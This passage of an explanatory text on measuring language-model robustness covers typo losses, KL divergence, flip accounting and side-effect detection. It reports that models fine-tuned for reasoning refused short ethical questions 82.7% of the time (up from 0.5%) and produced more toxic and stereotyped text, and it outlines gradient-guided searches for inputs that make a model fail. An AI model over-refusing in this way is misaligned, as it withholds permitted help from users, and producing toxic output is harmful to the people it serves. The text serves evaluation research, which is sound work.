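|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 60.1% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 61.1% | 1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9% | 25.9 points |

Clean accuracy did not predict how much a model would lose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean score of all 41 models but lost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The DeepSeek model had a lower clean score than both and lost more than either.

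Ganesh and colleagues recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input that is likely to contain typos, because its accuracy fell the least when typos were added. But on inputs with typos, it was only 1 point more accurate than Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a difference of five requests. Replacing Qwen2-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would narrow the gap between clean and typo accuracy by 10.4 points, of which 9.4 would come from lower clean accuracy. The replacement would give more correct answers overall only if more than 90% of requests contained typos. These figures rest on a single random set of typos, so the 1-point advantage may not be real.

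A model that is nearly always wrong on clean inputs has little accuracy to lose. SmolLM2-135M-Instruct got 0.6% of the clean requests right, so typos could lower its accuracy by at most 0.6 points. For this reason, Ganesh and colleagues discuss typo losses only for the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean requests.

Subtracting the clean score can reverse a ranking. Chan and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models with two newer Qwen2.5 models by their average negative log-likelihood (lower is better). The GPT-2 average was 0.59 higher on clean text and 0.44 higher after random tokens replaced 5% of the originals. GPT-2 predicted both texts worse, but its score deteriorated by 0.15 less, so subtracting the clean score would rank it as the more robust family. The two families divide text into different tokens, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but the same reversal can occur with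 any measure that subtracts a clean baseline.

### Measures of stability within one model

An evaluator can measure sensitivity without an answer key by running one model on the clean and the perturbed version of an input and comparing the outputs. *Top-choice match* is the share of inputs for which the model's most probable next token stays the same. KL divergence compares the full distributions. If P(x) is the probability of token x after the clean input and Q(x) its probability after the perturbed input, then

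KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Both distributions here come from the same model, whereas the KL divergence between a base and a modified model compares two models on the same input.

Answer flips and KL divergence can rank perturbations differently. The typo in the earlier example changed the top choice from option 2 to option 3, with a KL divergence of only 0.0009. The perturbation that raised option 2 from 0.48 to 0.95 didn't change the top choice, but its KL divergence is about 0.98 if option 3 falls to 0.03 and the other options share the remaining 0.02.

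In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) used both measures to test a different way of representing words. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Most models learn these numbers during training, so when a typo splits a word into different tokens, the new numbers may have little in common with the old ones. Shravan instead computes each token's embedding from its characters and their positions, so that tokens with similar spellings start with similar embeddings.

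Shravan trained two small models on the same text, one with learned embeddings and one with spelling-based embeddings, and gave them 110 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had a typo in a single word, such as "capitla" for "capital".

| | Learned embeddings | Spelling-based embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Top-choice match | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Average KL divergence, clean to typo | 0.859 | 0.794 |

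The spelling-based model was more stable on both measures, though the difference in top-choice match is nine prompts, measured on one trained copy of each model. It also predicted ordinary text slightly better in a separate comparison, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain its stability. The two models were trained separately from scratch, so these figures do not show what happens when developers modify an existing model.

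A model's prediction can stay the same when a typo is added to the prompt and still be wrong. After "Practice makes", the model with learned embeddings predicted "perfect", but with a typo it predicted "a". The spelling-based model predicted "it" both times. Top-choice match therefore counts the spelling-based model as robust and the other as fragile, although only the model with learned embeddings produced the expected word.

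On the ten geography prompts, the model with learned embeddings kept its top choice more often (70% against 50%) but had a higher KL divergence (1.41 against 1.04). Shravan attributes its higher match rate to common words such as "the", which it predicted with or without the typo. A few large values can dominate the average KL divergence. One misspelled proverb, "Every cloud has a silvr", gave the spelling-based model a KL divergence of 11.6, about 13% of its total over all 110 prompts.

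A model that always gives the same answer with the same probabilities, right or wrong, gets perfect scores for top-choice match (100%) and KL divergence (zero).

A less extreme change can also lower the KL divergence without making any answer more stable. Suppose a typo moves a model's probabilities for two options from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.60 and 0.40, which gives a KL divergence of 0.09. If developers make the model less confident by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling, the same typo moves them from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.55 and 0.45. The KL divergence falls to 0.03, but the model chooses the same option as before in every case.

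### What happened when developers trained on noisy text

A fine-tuning experiment shows that a stability measure can improve while a model becomes useless. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) studied *character noise*, which replaces characters with random ones at a chosen rate. They measured sensitivity mainly by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the model's output distributions on clean and noisy inputs. This is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it can't exceed about 0.69.

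Tao and colleagues first tried to make trained models more robust by updating the last four layers on pairs of clean and noisy text. The noise measure improved, but accuracy on downstream tasks fell to nearly 0%. Guessing would score 25% or 50% on the classification tasks used elsewhere in the paper, so the models had probably stopped producing usable labels.

They then reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, to a tenth of its earlier value. This preserved clean accuracy, but robustness rose by only 5 to 8 points on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The gain also depended on how robust the model was to begin with. With 10% of characters replaced, models that had kept their top choice on fewer than half of the inputs improved by 7 to 16 points on that measure, while those that had kept it on more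 than 60% did not improve.

Tao and colleagues had more success when they added noise during instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. They compared each noise-trained model with a control given the same training on clean text. Any further training can change a model, so comparing with the untouched base would mix that effect with the effect of the noise. The second task, AG-News, is to sort news stories into four topics.

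| Model and task | Clean accuracy, control → noise-trained | Accuracy at 30% noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AG-News | 67% → 68% | 46% → 59% | 21 → 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 90% → 87% | 57% → 62% | 33 → 25 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AG-News | 76% → 72% | 61% → 66% | 15 → 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SST-2 | 91% → 91% | 55% → 74% | 36 → 17 points |

In the first and last rows, the gap shrinks entirely because accuracy under noise improves. In the second row, lower accuracy on clean inputs accounts for 3 of the 8 points by which the gap shrinks, and in the third row for 4 of the 9. Tao and colleagues' statement that clean accuracy stayed within a point of the control holds for only two of the four comparisons.

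The third row looks worse when lower noise levels are included. On AG-News, the larger noise-trained model was 3 to 6 points less accurate than its control at every level from 5% to 20% noise, and was more accurate only at 30%. At 20% noise, the control scored 76%, the same as on clean inputs, and the noise-trained model scored 71%, 1 point below its clean score. These drops from clean accuracy are almost the same, so comparing them would miss that noise training had lowered accuracy by about 5 points. A user whose text contains a moderate number of errors would be better off with the control.

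Some of these differences may be due to chance. The control's accuracy rose from 76% to 78% when noise increased from 10% to 15%, and extra noise should not help, so changes of a point or two mean little. A deficit at all five noise levels up to 20% is harder to attribute to chance, although the same test items may be causing it at each level.

Noise training also reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence at 10% character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. That drop is not enough on its own to show a real gain, because the same training made some models much more accurate under heavy noise and others slightly less accurate on clean and mildly noisy text.

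The perturbation software can distort stability measures. When Tao and colleagues removed words at random, the procedure also tidied the spacing. Comparing the result with the raw text would have counted the effect of the new spacing as sensitivity to missing words, so they first tidied the clean text in the same way. Running clean inputs through the software with the noise set to zero is an easy way to detect such side effects.

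### Following each question through all four runs

To find out whether an intervention corrected the errors that the perturbation caused, the evaluator compares the results question by question, because even accurate figures for all four runs do not show this. Suppose the base model's answers to the 1,000 questions divide as follows.

| Base model | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|
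| Right when clean | 670 | 130 |
| Wrong when clean | 30 | 170 |

The perturbation caused the base model's errors on the 130 questions in the top right cell. The model misses another 170 in both versions, so the perturbation didn't cause those errors. The model answers 30 questions correctly only in the perturbed version, which reduces the net drop in correct answers from 130 to 100.

Intervention A has 50 wrong-to-right flips on the perturbed questions. If 40 of them are among the 130 questions that the base model missed only when perturbed, A has repaired 31% of the damage. The other 10 are then among the 170 that the base model also missed when clean, so they reflect either a general improvement or chance. If the model with A also answers the clean versions of those 10 correctly, the improvement is probably general.

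If the 50 flips had been spread evenly over all 300 errors, only about 22 would have fallen among the 130, rather than 40. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that A learned to resist the perturbation. The base model answers those 130 questions correctly when they are clean, so when they are perturbed the correct answer may rank just below the one it chooses, and almost any change to the model could restore some of them. A control like the one Tao and colleagues used would help separate the two effects. If the same amount of training on clean text repaired 25 of the 130, only 15 of A's 40 repairs could be credited to training on perturbed inputs.

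The evaluator should keep the base model's 130 errors as the reference group instead of counting the modified model's own perturbation-caused errors. A question leaves that second count if the modified model gets both versions right, but also if it gets both wrong. C's totals could arise like this:

| C's answers to the 130 questions | Number | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 30 | narrows it, by repairing the perturbed answer |
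| Wrong in both versions | 45 | narrows it, by losing the clean answer |
| Right only when clean | 55 | none |

Suppose C also gets both versions wrong on 15 of the 670 questions that the base model always got right, and gets only the perturbed version right on 5 of the 170 that the base model always missed. C then answers 740 clean and 720 perturbed questions correctly, as before. It makes 55 perturbation-caused errors, 58% fewer than the base model's 130, but it has repaired only 30 of those 130, or 23%. The other 45 no longer count as perturbation-caused because C now gets the clean version wrong too.

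The repaired share can also mislead if the evaluator reports it alone. Suppose every question has four options and the correct answers are spread evenly among them. A model that always picks option 1 would get about a quarter of the 130 right by chance, so its repaired share would be about 25%, close to A's 31%. Counting right-to-wrong flips reveals the difference, because this model would also break about 525 of the base model's 700 correct answers to perturbed questions, while A breaks 10.

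Some of the 130 errors may be impossible to repair. If a typo changed a number in the question, for example, an intervention could restore the original answer only by guessing the original number. Reading a sample of the unrepaired errors shows what share of the 130 could be repaired at most.

### Perturbations chosen to make a particular model fail

So far, both models have faced the same perturbed questions. Security researchers often search instead for a perturbation that makes a particular model fail, because an attacker would do the same.

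Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, explain why a search finds more damaging changes than random noise does. A model's *loss* on an example is higher when it gives the correct answer less probability, and the *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. For a small change δ to an input x,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + gradient · δ.

The last term is large when δ points along the gradient. Models represent inputs in a space with many dimensions, where a random change is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so this term averages close to zero. A letter can't change by a small amount, so for typos Cohen and colleagues list the possible character edits and use the gradient to pick the most harmful.

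Chan and colleagues compared searched and random token replacements in text. They chose random positions, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the negative log-likelihood most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, GPT-2's score rose from 3.9 to 11.0 with searched replacements and to 8.5 with random ones. Searched replacements did more harm than random ones in all six models tested.

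The harm also depended on how thorough the search was. With a shortlist of one token, GPT-2's score reached only 8.9, little more than with random tokens. With a shortlist of 100, it reached 11.7. A model that holds up under one search might therefore still fail under a more thorough one, and a comparison between two models is fair only if both are searched equally hard.

The *robustness negative flips* that Angioni and colleagues count in image classifiers depend on such a search. If a search against the old model produces the altered image x′, and a search against the new model produces x″, the robustness negative flip rate is the share of images for which

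old model(x′) is correct and new model(x″) is wrong.

The two models are tested on different inputs because the most damaging alteration depends on the model. The old model counts as correct on an image only if the search finds no alteration that makes it misclassify the image, so if the search were perfect, also testing it on x″ would not change the result.

Angioni and colleagues compared seven published classifiers, all trained to resist adversarial attacks, on 2,000 small photographs. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Whenever a more robust classifier replaced a less robust one, about 2% to 6% of images became vulnerable. In one replacement, the error rate under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images, because 144 became safe and 126 became vulnerable.

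In the same experiments, one update had the opposite effect to intervention C, improving clean accuracy but greatly reducing robustness. Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned one of the replacement classifiers on unaltered images with the penalty that Yan and colleagues designed to prevent negative flips. Its clean error rate fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, and negative flips on unaltered images fell from 3.27% to 1.12%. Under attack, however, its error rate rose from 40.65% to 84.05% and robustness negative flips rose from 5.25% to 40.35%, a loss that tests on unaltered images alone would have missed.

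Their own method, which applies the penalty to altered images, avoided the collapse but otherwise improved robustness little. Over the ten replacements they studied, it reduced robustness negative flips by an average of 0.18 points and clean error by 1.62 points, compared with simply swapping the classifiers.

When an attack searches for an altered image within an allowed limit, the search also covers the unaltered image, so a model that gets that image wrong also fails the attack. No image can then be wrong when clean and right under attack, so the group of 30 in the running example would be empty and the gap would equal the number of errors caused by the perturbation. The gap could still narrow because the model lost accuracy on clean images.

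### A fixed set or a fresh search

Searching for altered inputs against the base model only, then testing both models on them, favours the modified model. Suppose each question has 20 possible typos and each model fails on 2 of them, with the modified model's 2 unrelated to the base model's. The search picks a typo that makes the base model fail, so the base model gets every question wrong. The modified model fails on that typo only 10% of the time, so the intervention seems to have removed 90% of the errors. A fresh search against the modified model would find a typo that makes it fail on every question too, because it is exactly as vulnerable as the base model.

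Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias would usually be smaller than this. Chan and colleagues searched separately against each language model, and Angioni and colleagues did the same for image classifiers, so neither study shows how large the bias is. An evaluator can measure it by searching against each model, then testing both models on both sets of altered inputs. If the modified model does well on the set found against the base model but badly on the set found against itself, the intervention has moved the weakness to other inputs.

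A fresh search can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. A spell-checker placed in front of the model may stop the search from calculating a gradient through the whole system, so the search fails more often even if typos that defeat the system still exist. Trying many typos directly, without the gradient, guards against this.

For accidental typos and ordinary rewordings, a fixed set of inputs that the evaluator draws without reference to either model is better. Both models are tested on the same inputs, so flips in each direction and the repaired share remain meaningful, and the error rates reflect what users are likely to encounter. If someone may try to make the model fail, the evaluator also needs to search anew for inputs that cause failures in each model, with equal effort, because an attacker will adapt to the new model too.

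## What does KL divergence from the base model measure, and does a low value mean nothing was lost?

An intervention can shift a model's probabilities without flipping any answer on the test set, and the shift may matter on questions outside that set. KL divergence measures the size of the shift. A low value on a set of prompts means that the modified model behaves much like the base model on those prompts. It doesn't show whether the intervention worked or how much the model changed on other prompts.

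### One token, then a whole answer

The formula is the one used earlier to compare clean and perturbed inputs, but P(x) is now the base model's probability for token x and Q(x) the modified model's, on the same input:

KL(base‖modified) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The logarithm is positive for tokens that have become less likely and negative for tokens that have become more likely. KL divergence weights each token's logarithm by the token's probability under the base model. The unit is the *nat* when the logarithms are natural. Some software uses base-2 logarithms, which give values 44% larger for the same change.

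Suppose the base model gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the modified model gives them 0.9999 and 0.0001. The divergence is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) = −0.010 + 0.046 = 0.036 nats.

The positive part comes entirely from the rare option, whose probability has fallen a hundredfold.

For a longer answer, the evaluator gives both models the same prompt and partial answer, calculates the divergence at each token, and averages over tokens and prompts. If the base model wrote the answers, the *sum* over each answer's tokens, averaged over many answers, equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers.

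A common shortcut computes ln(P/Q) only for the token that the base model generated. This is correct on average but noisy. In the example, 99 draws in 100 give −0.01 and one gives 4.6. A sample of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of missing the rare option, and the estimate is then −0.01, although a true KL divergence cannot be negative. Summing over all possible tokens at each position removes this source of noise. It needs no extra runs because the models compute those probabilities anyway, but some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

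### Which model comes first

KL divergence changes when the two models swap places. Weighted by the modified model, the same example gives

0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.99) + 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.01) = 0.0095 nats,

about a quarter of the earlier value. The modified model almost never picks the rare option, so its near-disappearance hardly counts.

A new behaviour has the opposite effect. Suppose the base model begins its reply with a refusal 0.01% of the time and the modified model does so 2% of the time. The divergence is 0.020 nats when weighted by the base model and 0.086 nats when weighted by the modified model. Weighting by the base model therefore makes the measure more sensitive to behaviours the model has lost, while weighting by the modified model makes it more sensitive to behaviours it has gained.

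Papers use the names "forward" and "reverse" KL for different divergences, so a report should write out the formula. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) use "forward" for the divergence weighted by the base model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) use it for a divergence that is weighted by an ideal model, the target of training, and does not involve the base model.

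Chen and colleagues also show how much the direction of the divergence can matter when training minimises it. In a simplified simulation, one bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for a new task, and training moves a model towards the new curve. A model with a single peak lost 64% of its overlap with the old curve under the forward version and 70% under the reverse. A model with two peaks, which they consider closer to a real language model, lost 12 points of overlap under the forward version and kept its old peak largely intact under the reverse.

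### Other choices that change the number

Papers often leave out the source of the prompts used to measure KL. *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, describes its KL as measured on "new-task prompts" in the results and on "evaluation prompts" in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the prompts came from the task the model was learning or from the benchmarks that tested what it forgot. A report on a robustness intervention has to state at least whether the prompts were clean or perturbed.

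The KL value also depends on which text the models read after the prompt. If the base model wrote that text, the comparison leaves out continuations that only the modified model would write. In the refusal example, it would include the 2% chance of starting a refusal but not what the model writes next. Text from the modified model covers those continuations. A fixed reference answer is convenient because it stays the same for every intervention, but it may be text that neither model would write.

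The average KL divergence per token can be small even when the total over an answer is large. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer adds up to 2 nats. The same average could come from a tiny shift at every token or from a 2-nat shift at a single one, such as the word "not". The result also depends on the averaging method. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens that each shift by 1 nat, and another has 990 tokens that don't shift. Pooling all 1,000 tokens gives an average of 0.01 nats, while averaging within each answer first gives 0.5.

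On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary or over only the answer letters, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.30 and all other tokens 0.10, and the modified model gives them 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. A is twice as likely as B in both models, so the divergence over the rescaled letters is zero. Over the whole vocabulary it is about 0.79 nats, because the modified model starts its answer with something other than A or B 70% of the time, which would be a problem for software that expects a letter.

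Computing KL divergence over the whole vocabulary can also exaggerate a change. Many models have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space in front. If the base model splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between them and the modified model reverses the split, the divergence is 1.76 nats, although both models answer A every time.

Averages over prompts hide how the change is distributed. If 60 of the 1,000 questions in the running example shift by 0.5 nats and the rest stay the same, the average is 0.03 nats. It is also 0.03 if every question shifts by 0.03 nats. The 95th percentile distinguishes the two cases, at 0.5 nats in the first and 0.03 in the second. Reading the prompts with the highest values is often more informative than the average or the percentile.

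### Why a low value can be good or bad

KL divergence measures the size of a change, not whether it helped. If the base model gives a right and a wrong answer probability 0.5 each, raising either one to 0.9 gives a KL divergence of 0.51 nats.

A low KL divergence from the base model is usually good on clean inputs. For example, a spell-checker that leaves those inputs unchanged gives exactly zero. On perturbed inputs, zero would mean that the intervention had no effect on the model's output.

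Suppose the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on a clean question, but only 0.3 when the user hints at a wrong answer. A successful intervention might raise the 0.3 to 0.75, and a harmful one might lower it to 0.05. On the hinted question, the successful intervention diverges more from the base model, at 0.45 nats compared with 0.32 for the harmful one.

The KL divergence between the base model on the clean question and the modified model on the hinted one distinguishes the two outcomes. It is 0.53 nats before any intervention. The successful change reduces it to 0.007, and the harmful change raises it to 1.91. This comparison treats the base model's answer to the clean question as the ideal, even where that answer is wrong, so it suits consistency training better than methods that train on correct answers.

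| | Low KL on perturbed inputs | High KL on perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low KL on clean inputs | The intervention may have done very little | The change is concentrated where developers intended it |
| High KL on clean inputs | Side effects, with little sign of a benefit | The model has changed broadly |

Accuracy is still needed to tell whether the changes in the right-hand column improved the answers. A low average in the left-hand column doesn't prove failure either. In the earlier example, 60 questions that each moved by 0.5 nats gave an average of only 0.03 nats, and intervention A produced the same number of flips.

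### KL as a warning of lost abilities

Much of the interest in KL comes from research on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of existing abilities when a model learns something new. Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them.

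Finding out what predicts the losses takes far more training runs than are practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small, simple network instead. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by whether they were even or odd, so any even number was a correct label for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. This produced about 500 versions of the network for each training method, including checkpoints saved during training.

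They tried many measures of how far each network had moved from its starting point. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure accounted for when they fitted a quadratic curve (1 would be a perfect fit).

| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the digits, weighted by the base model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the digits, weighted by the modified model | 0.93 |
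| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) on the digits | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in the activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Surprisingly, KL divergence measured on the digits predicted forgetting on the clothing. This suggests that an evaluator could get a warning about lost abilities without testing them.

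To test whether moving less causes less forgetting, rather than just correlating with it, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each digit, the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence from the starting network. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on two other sets of correct labels caused different amounts of forgetting, but the results for both lay on the same curve when plotted against KL divergence.

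The fit was weaker for language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to imprecise estimates of KL and accuracy. Whatever the cause, the scatter is large enough that a model with a lower KL can have lost more than one with a higher KL. They also say they cannot explain why a shift on the new task disrupts old abilities, and that they have not tested the largest models.

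When developers train a model on perturbed questions, those questions are the new task, and an effective intervention has to change the model's outputs on them. If the finding carries over to robustness interventions, a larger KL on perturbed questions is a sign of both a bigger effect and a bigger risk to other abilities. It would then make sense to compare interventions that repair the same number of errors and prefer the one with the lower KL. This is a guess, because nobody in this line of work trained models to resist typos, rewordings or hints.

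### Later tests of the prediction

Khan and colleagues found the same tendency across several fine-tuning methods. Models that had moved further from the base forgot more, in what the paper calls a strong monotonic relationship. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned new tasks by supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, fell from 80.5% to 42.7%. After reinforcement learning, it was 80.2%.

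However, the methods compared fall into two groups. The supervised methods had high KL and a lot of forgetting, while reinforcement learning and Khan's method had little of either. Two groups that far apart would produce a rising trend even if KL and forgetting were unrelated within each group.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found mixed results on whether KL tracks forgetting in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They taught models new facts from two collections, one of 5,000 invented news stories and the other of about 3,200 biomedical documents. They then correlated the average KL per token on the training text with the drop in performance on tests of instruction following and mathematics. A positive correlation means that higher KL came with more forgetting.

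| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The biomedical results in the table are weak evidence against the prediction. Three of the four correlations have the wrong sign, so they appear to contradict the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, but each correlation is based on only six results, a limit that Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six results, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significantly different from zero at the 5% level, and none of the eight is close to that. The news results are equally weak evidence for the prediction, for the same reason.

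There are also two reasons to expect a different result here. Biomedical training generally caused smaller losses, so there is less forgetting to predict. And a model has less freedom to learn a document while staying close to the base, because a document doesn't allow many correct answers the way the digit task did, where some digits could take any even label.

Penalising movement away from the base model during training should prevent the losses if that movement causes them, but the results were mixed when Padmanabhan and colleagues tried one strength of penalty. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned the news stories, its mathematics score fell by 13.4 points without the penalty and by 1.1 with it, although it also learned fewer of the new facts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty barely helped, reducing the loss from 25.4 points to 22.3. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's instruction-following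 score fell more with the penalty (20.4 points) than without it (17.1).

Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty and found a similar balance of gains and losses in every case except Llama models learning to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty and still found little forgetting. Checking whether a training recipe includes a KL penalty is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the result.

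A single KL figure also doesn't show which ability has declined. After ordinary fine-tuning on the news stories, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 25.4 points in mathematics, 14.9 in instruction following and 9.2 in coding. On the other four tests, which cover general knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the changes ranged from −4.6 to +0.9 points. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the abilities most at risk were those the model had gained late in its original training. A developer who fine-tunes a model for robustness could reasonably check those abilities first.

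### What a low value guarantees

A mathematical limit connects KL to test scores. Suppose a test gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and the model samples its answers from its probabilities. Then, for a given prompt,

change in expected score ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

The score can change only if probability moves between better and worse answers. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves, so a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most that much. *Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result that holds for KL in either direction, limits total variation to √(KL / 2). Khan and colleagues derive a limit twice as large, √(2 × KL), because their proof uses twice the total variation, which is unnecessary for scores between 0 and 1. The smaller limit also holds for the average score change over the test prompts, using the average KL over those prompts.

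| KL divergence per answer | Largest possible change in average score |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 1 point |
| 0.02 nats | 10 points |
| 0.5 nats | 50 points |
| 2 nats | 100 points |

These values are for whole answers. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer reaches 2 nats, and the limit no longer excludes any size of change. To guarantee a change of at most 1 point for an answer of that length, the average would have to be no more than one millionth of a nat per token.

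Actual changes are usually much smaller than the limit, partly because the limit covers the case where all the probability that moves goes between right and wrong answers. A model that starts to phrase its correct solutions differently can have a very high KL and the same score. Pinsker's inequality can also overstate how much probability moves. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, only 0.0099 of the probability moves, so the expected score can change by at most 1 point, but the inequality gives limits of 13 points from the base-weighted KL and 7 from the modified-weighted one.

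The limit applies only to sampled answers, whereas many evaluators take the model's most likely answer. In the earlier typo example, the KL divergence of 0.0009 limits the change in expected score to about 2 points, yet the model's most likely answer changed.

The limit also requires the KL and the score to come from the same prompts, so a KL of zero on 1,000 multiple-choice questions does not guarantee that the model still writes letters as the base model would. Khan and colleagues present the limit as a reason why KL predicts forgetting, but it does not support the more useful prediction of Shenfeld and colleagues that KL on a new task forecasts losses on old ones.

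### Side effects outside the chosen prompts

Averaging KL divergence over prompts can hide a change on rare ones. If one prompt in a thousand shifts by 5 nats and the others stay the same, the average is 0.005 nats. If the evaluator's set contains no prompts of that kind, the measured average is zero.

Researchers can measure KL on prompts where a change would do the most harm. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with the models they came from, using prompts that test for toxic language, stereotypes, leaks of private data and similar problems. They report that larger KL divergences on these prompts often came with larger deteriorations.

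Tests of reasoning alone would have missed these problems. Accuracy on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems rose from 49.8% to 70.8%. But models that had learned reasoning by supervised fine-tuning scored 41.9% for toxicity under neutral instructions, compared with 17.7% for the original models. They also refused to answer short ethical questions 82.7% of the time, up from 0.5%.

Even within one topic, Kini and colleagues' results depended on the wording of the instructions. Under neutral instructions, these models gave stereotyped responses about as often as the originals (4.5% against 4.9%). Under instructions that encouraged bias without naming a group, they did so more often than the originals (6.9% against 1.8%). An evaluator who used only the neutral instructions would have missed this increase.

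Choosing sensitive prompts works only if the evaluator can guess what might go wrong. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, instead search for differences that nobody specified in advance. Their method has these steps:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups of similar ones, and have both models answer them.
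2. Show another language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe in a sentence how the two models differ.
3. Give that description to a second judge model, along with fresh answers from the same group. The judge scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other, without knowing which model wrote it.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance. Because the method tests many descriptions at once, a statistical correction limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

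The result is a list of plain-language statements, whereas KL gives a single number. To test whether the method finds real changes, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a particular persona and searched for differences from an ordinary copy. They repeated this four times for each of 36 personas, using 35 groups of prompts on other subjects. In every run, at least one group produced a description that matched the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did.

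The descriptions also applied to new answers. Given one answer from each model, the judge would rank the two correctly about 94% of the time within the group that had produced the description and 88% of the time in other groups, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was easy in some respects, because Pope and colleagues had picked personas that show clearly in written answers, and an instruction to adopt a persona is not a subtle change.

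Real interventions were harder to describe. *Reasoning distillation* trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, and *knowledge editing* changes specific facts in a model. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed the test and how often the judge ranked pairs of answers correctly within the same group.

| Prompts | Reasoning distillation | Knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|
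| Statements about personality and behaviour | 108 of 135 passed; 74% | 41 of 135 passed; 63% |
| Prompts that may elicit stereotypes | 25 of 50 passed; 70% | 37 of 50 passed; 71% |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 13 of 15 passed; 71% | 13 of 15 passed; 71% |

Pope and colleagues say that their method distinguishes large interventions from subtle ones. The broader intervention produced far more confirmed differences on the personality prompts, which supports this, but the narrower one produced more on the stereotype prompts. The number of confirmed differences therefore depends on the prompts as well as the intervention, and neither it nor KL measures total damage.

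A confirmed difference may also be harmless, such as a habit of giving longer explanations, so someone still has to judge whether it matters. The method can find only changes that show up on the prompts it starts with. For a robustness intervention, those prompts should include clean requests like those users send, as well as the questions developers used to train or test it. None of the three case studies by Pope and colleagues tested such an intervention, so it is unknown how well the search would work on one.

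## How many changed answers does a given KL divergence imply?

As the earlier typo example showed, the size of a KL divergence does not determine whether an answer changes. Suppose an intervention shifts a model's probabilities for a question's three options in one of these two ways.

| Base model | Modified model | KL divergence | Total variation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.027 nats | 0.10 | stays the same |
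| 0.42, 0.40, 0.18 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.18 | 0.001 nats | 0.02 | changes |

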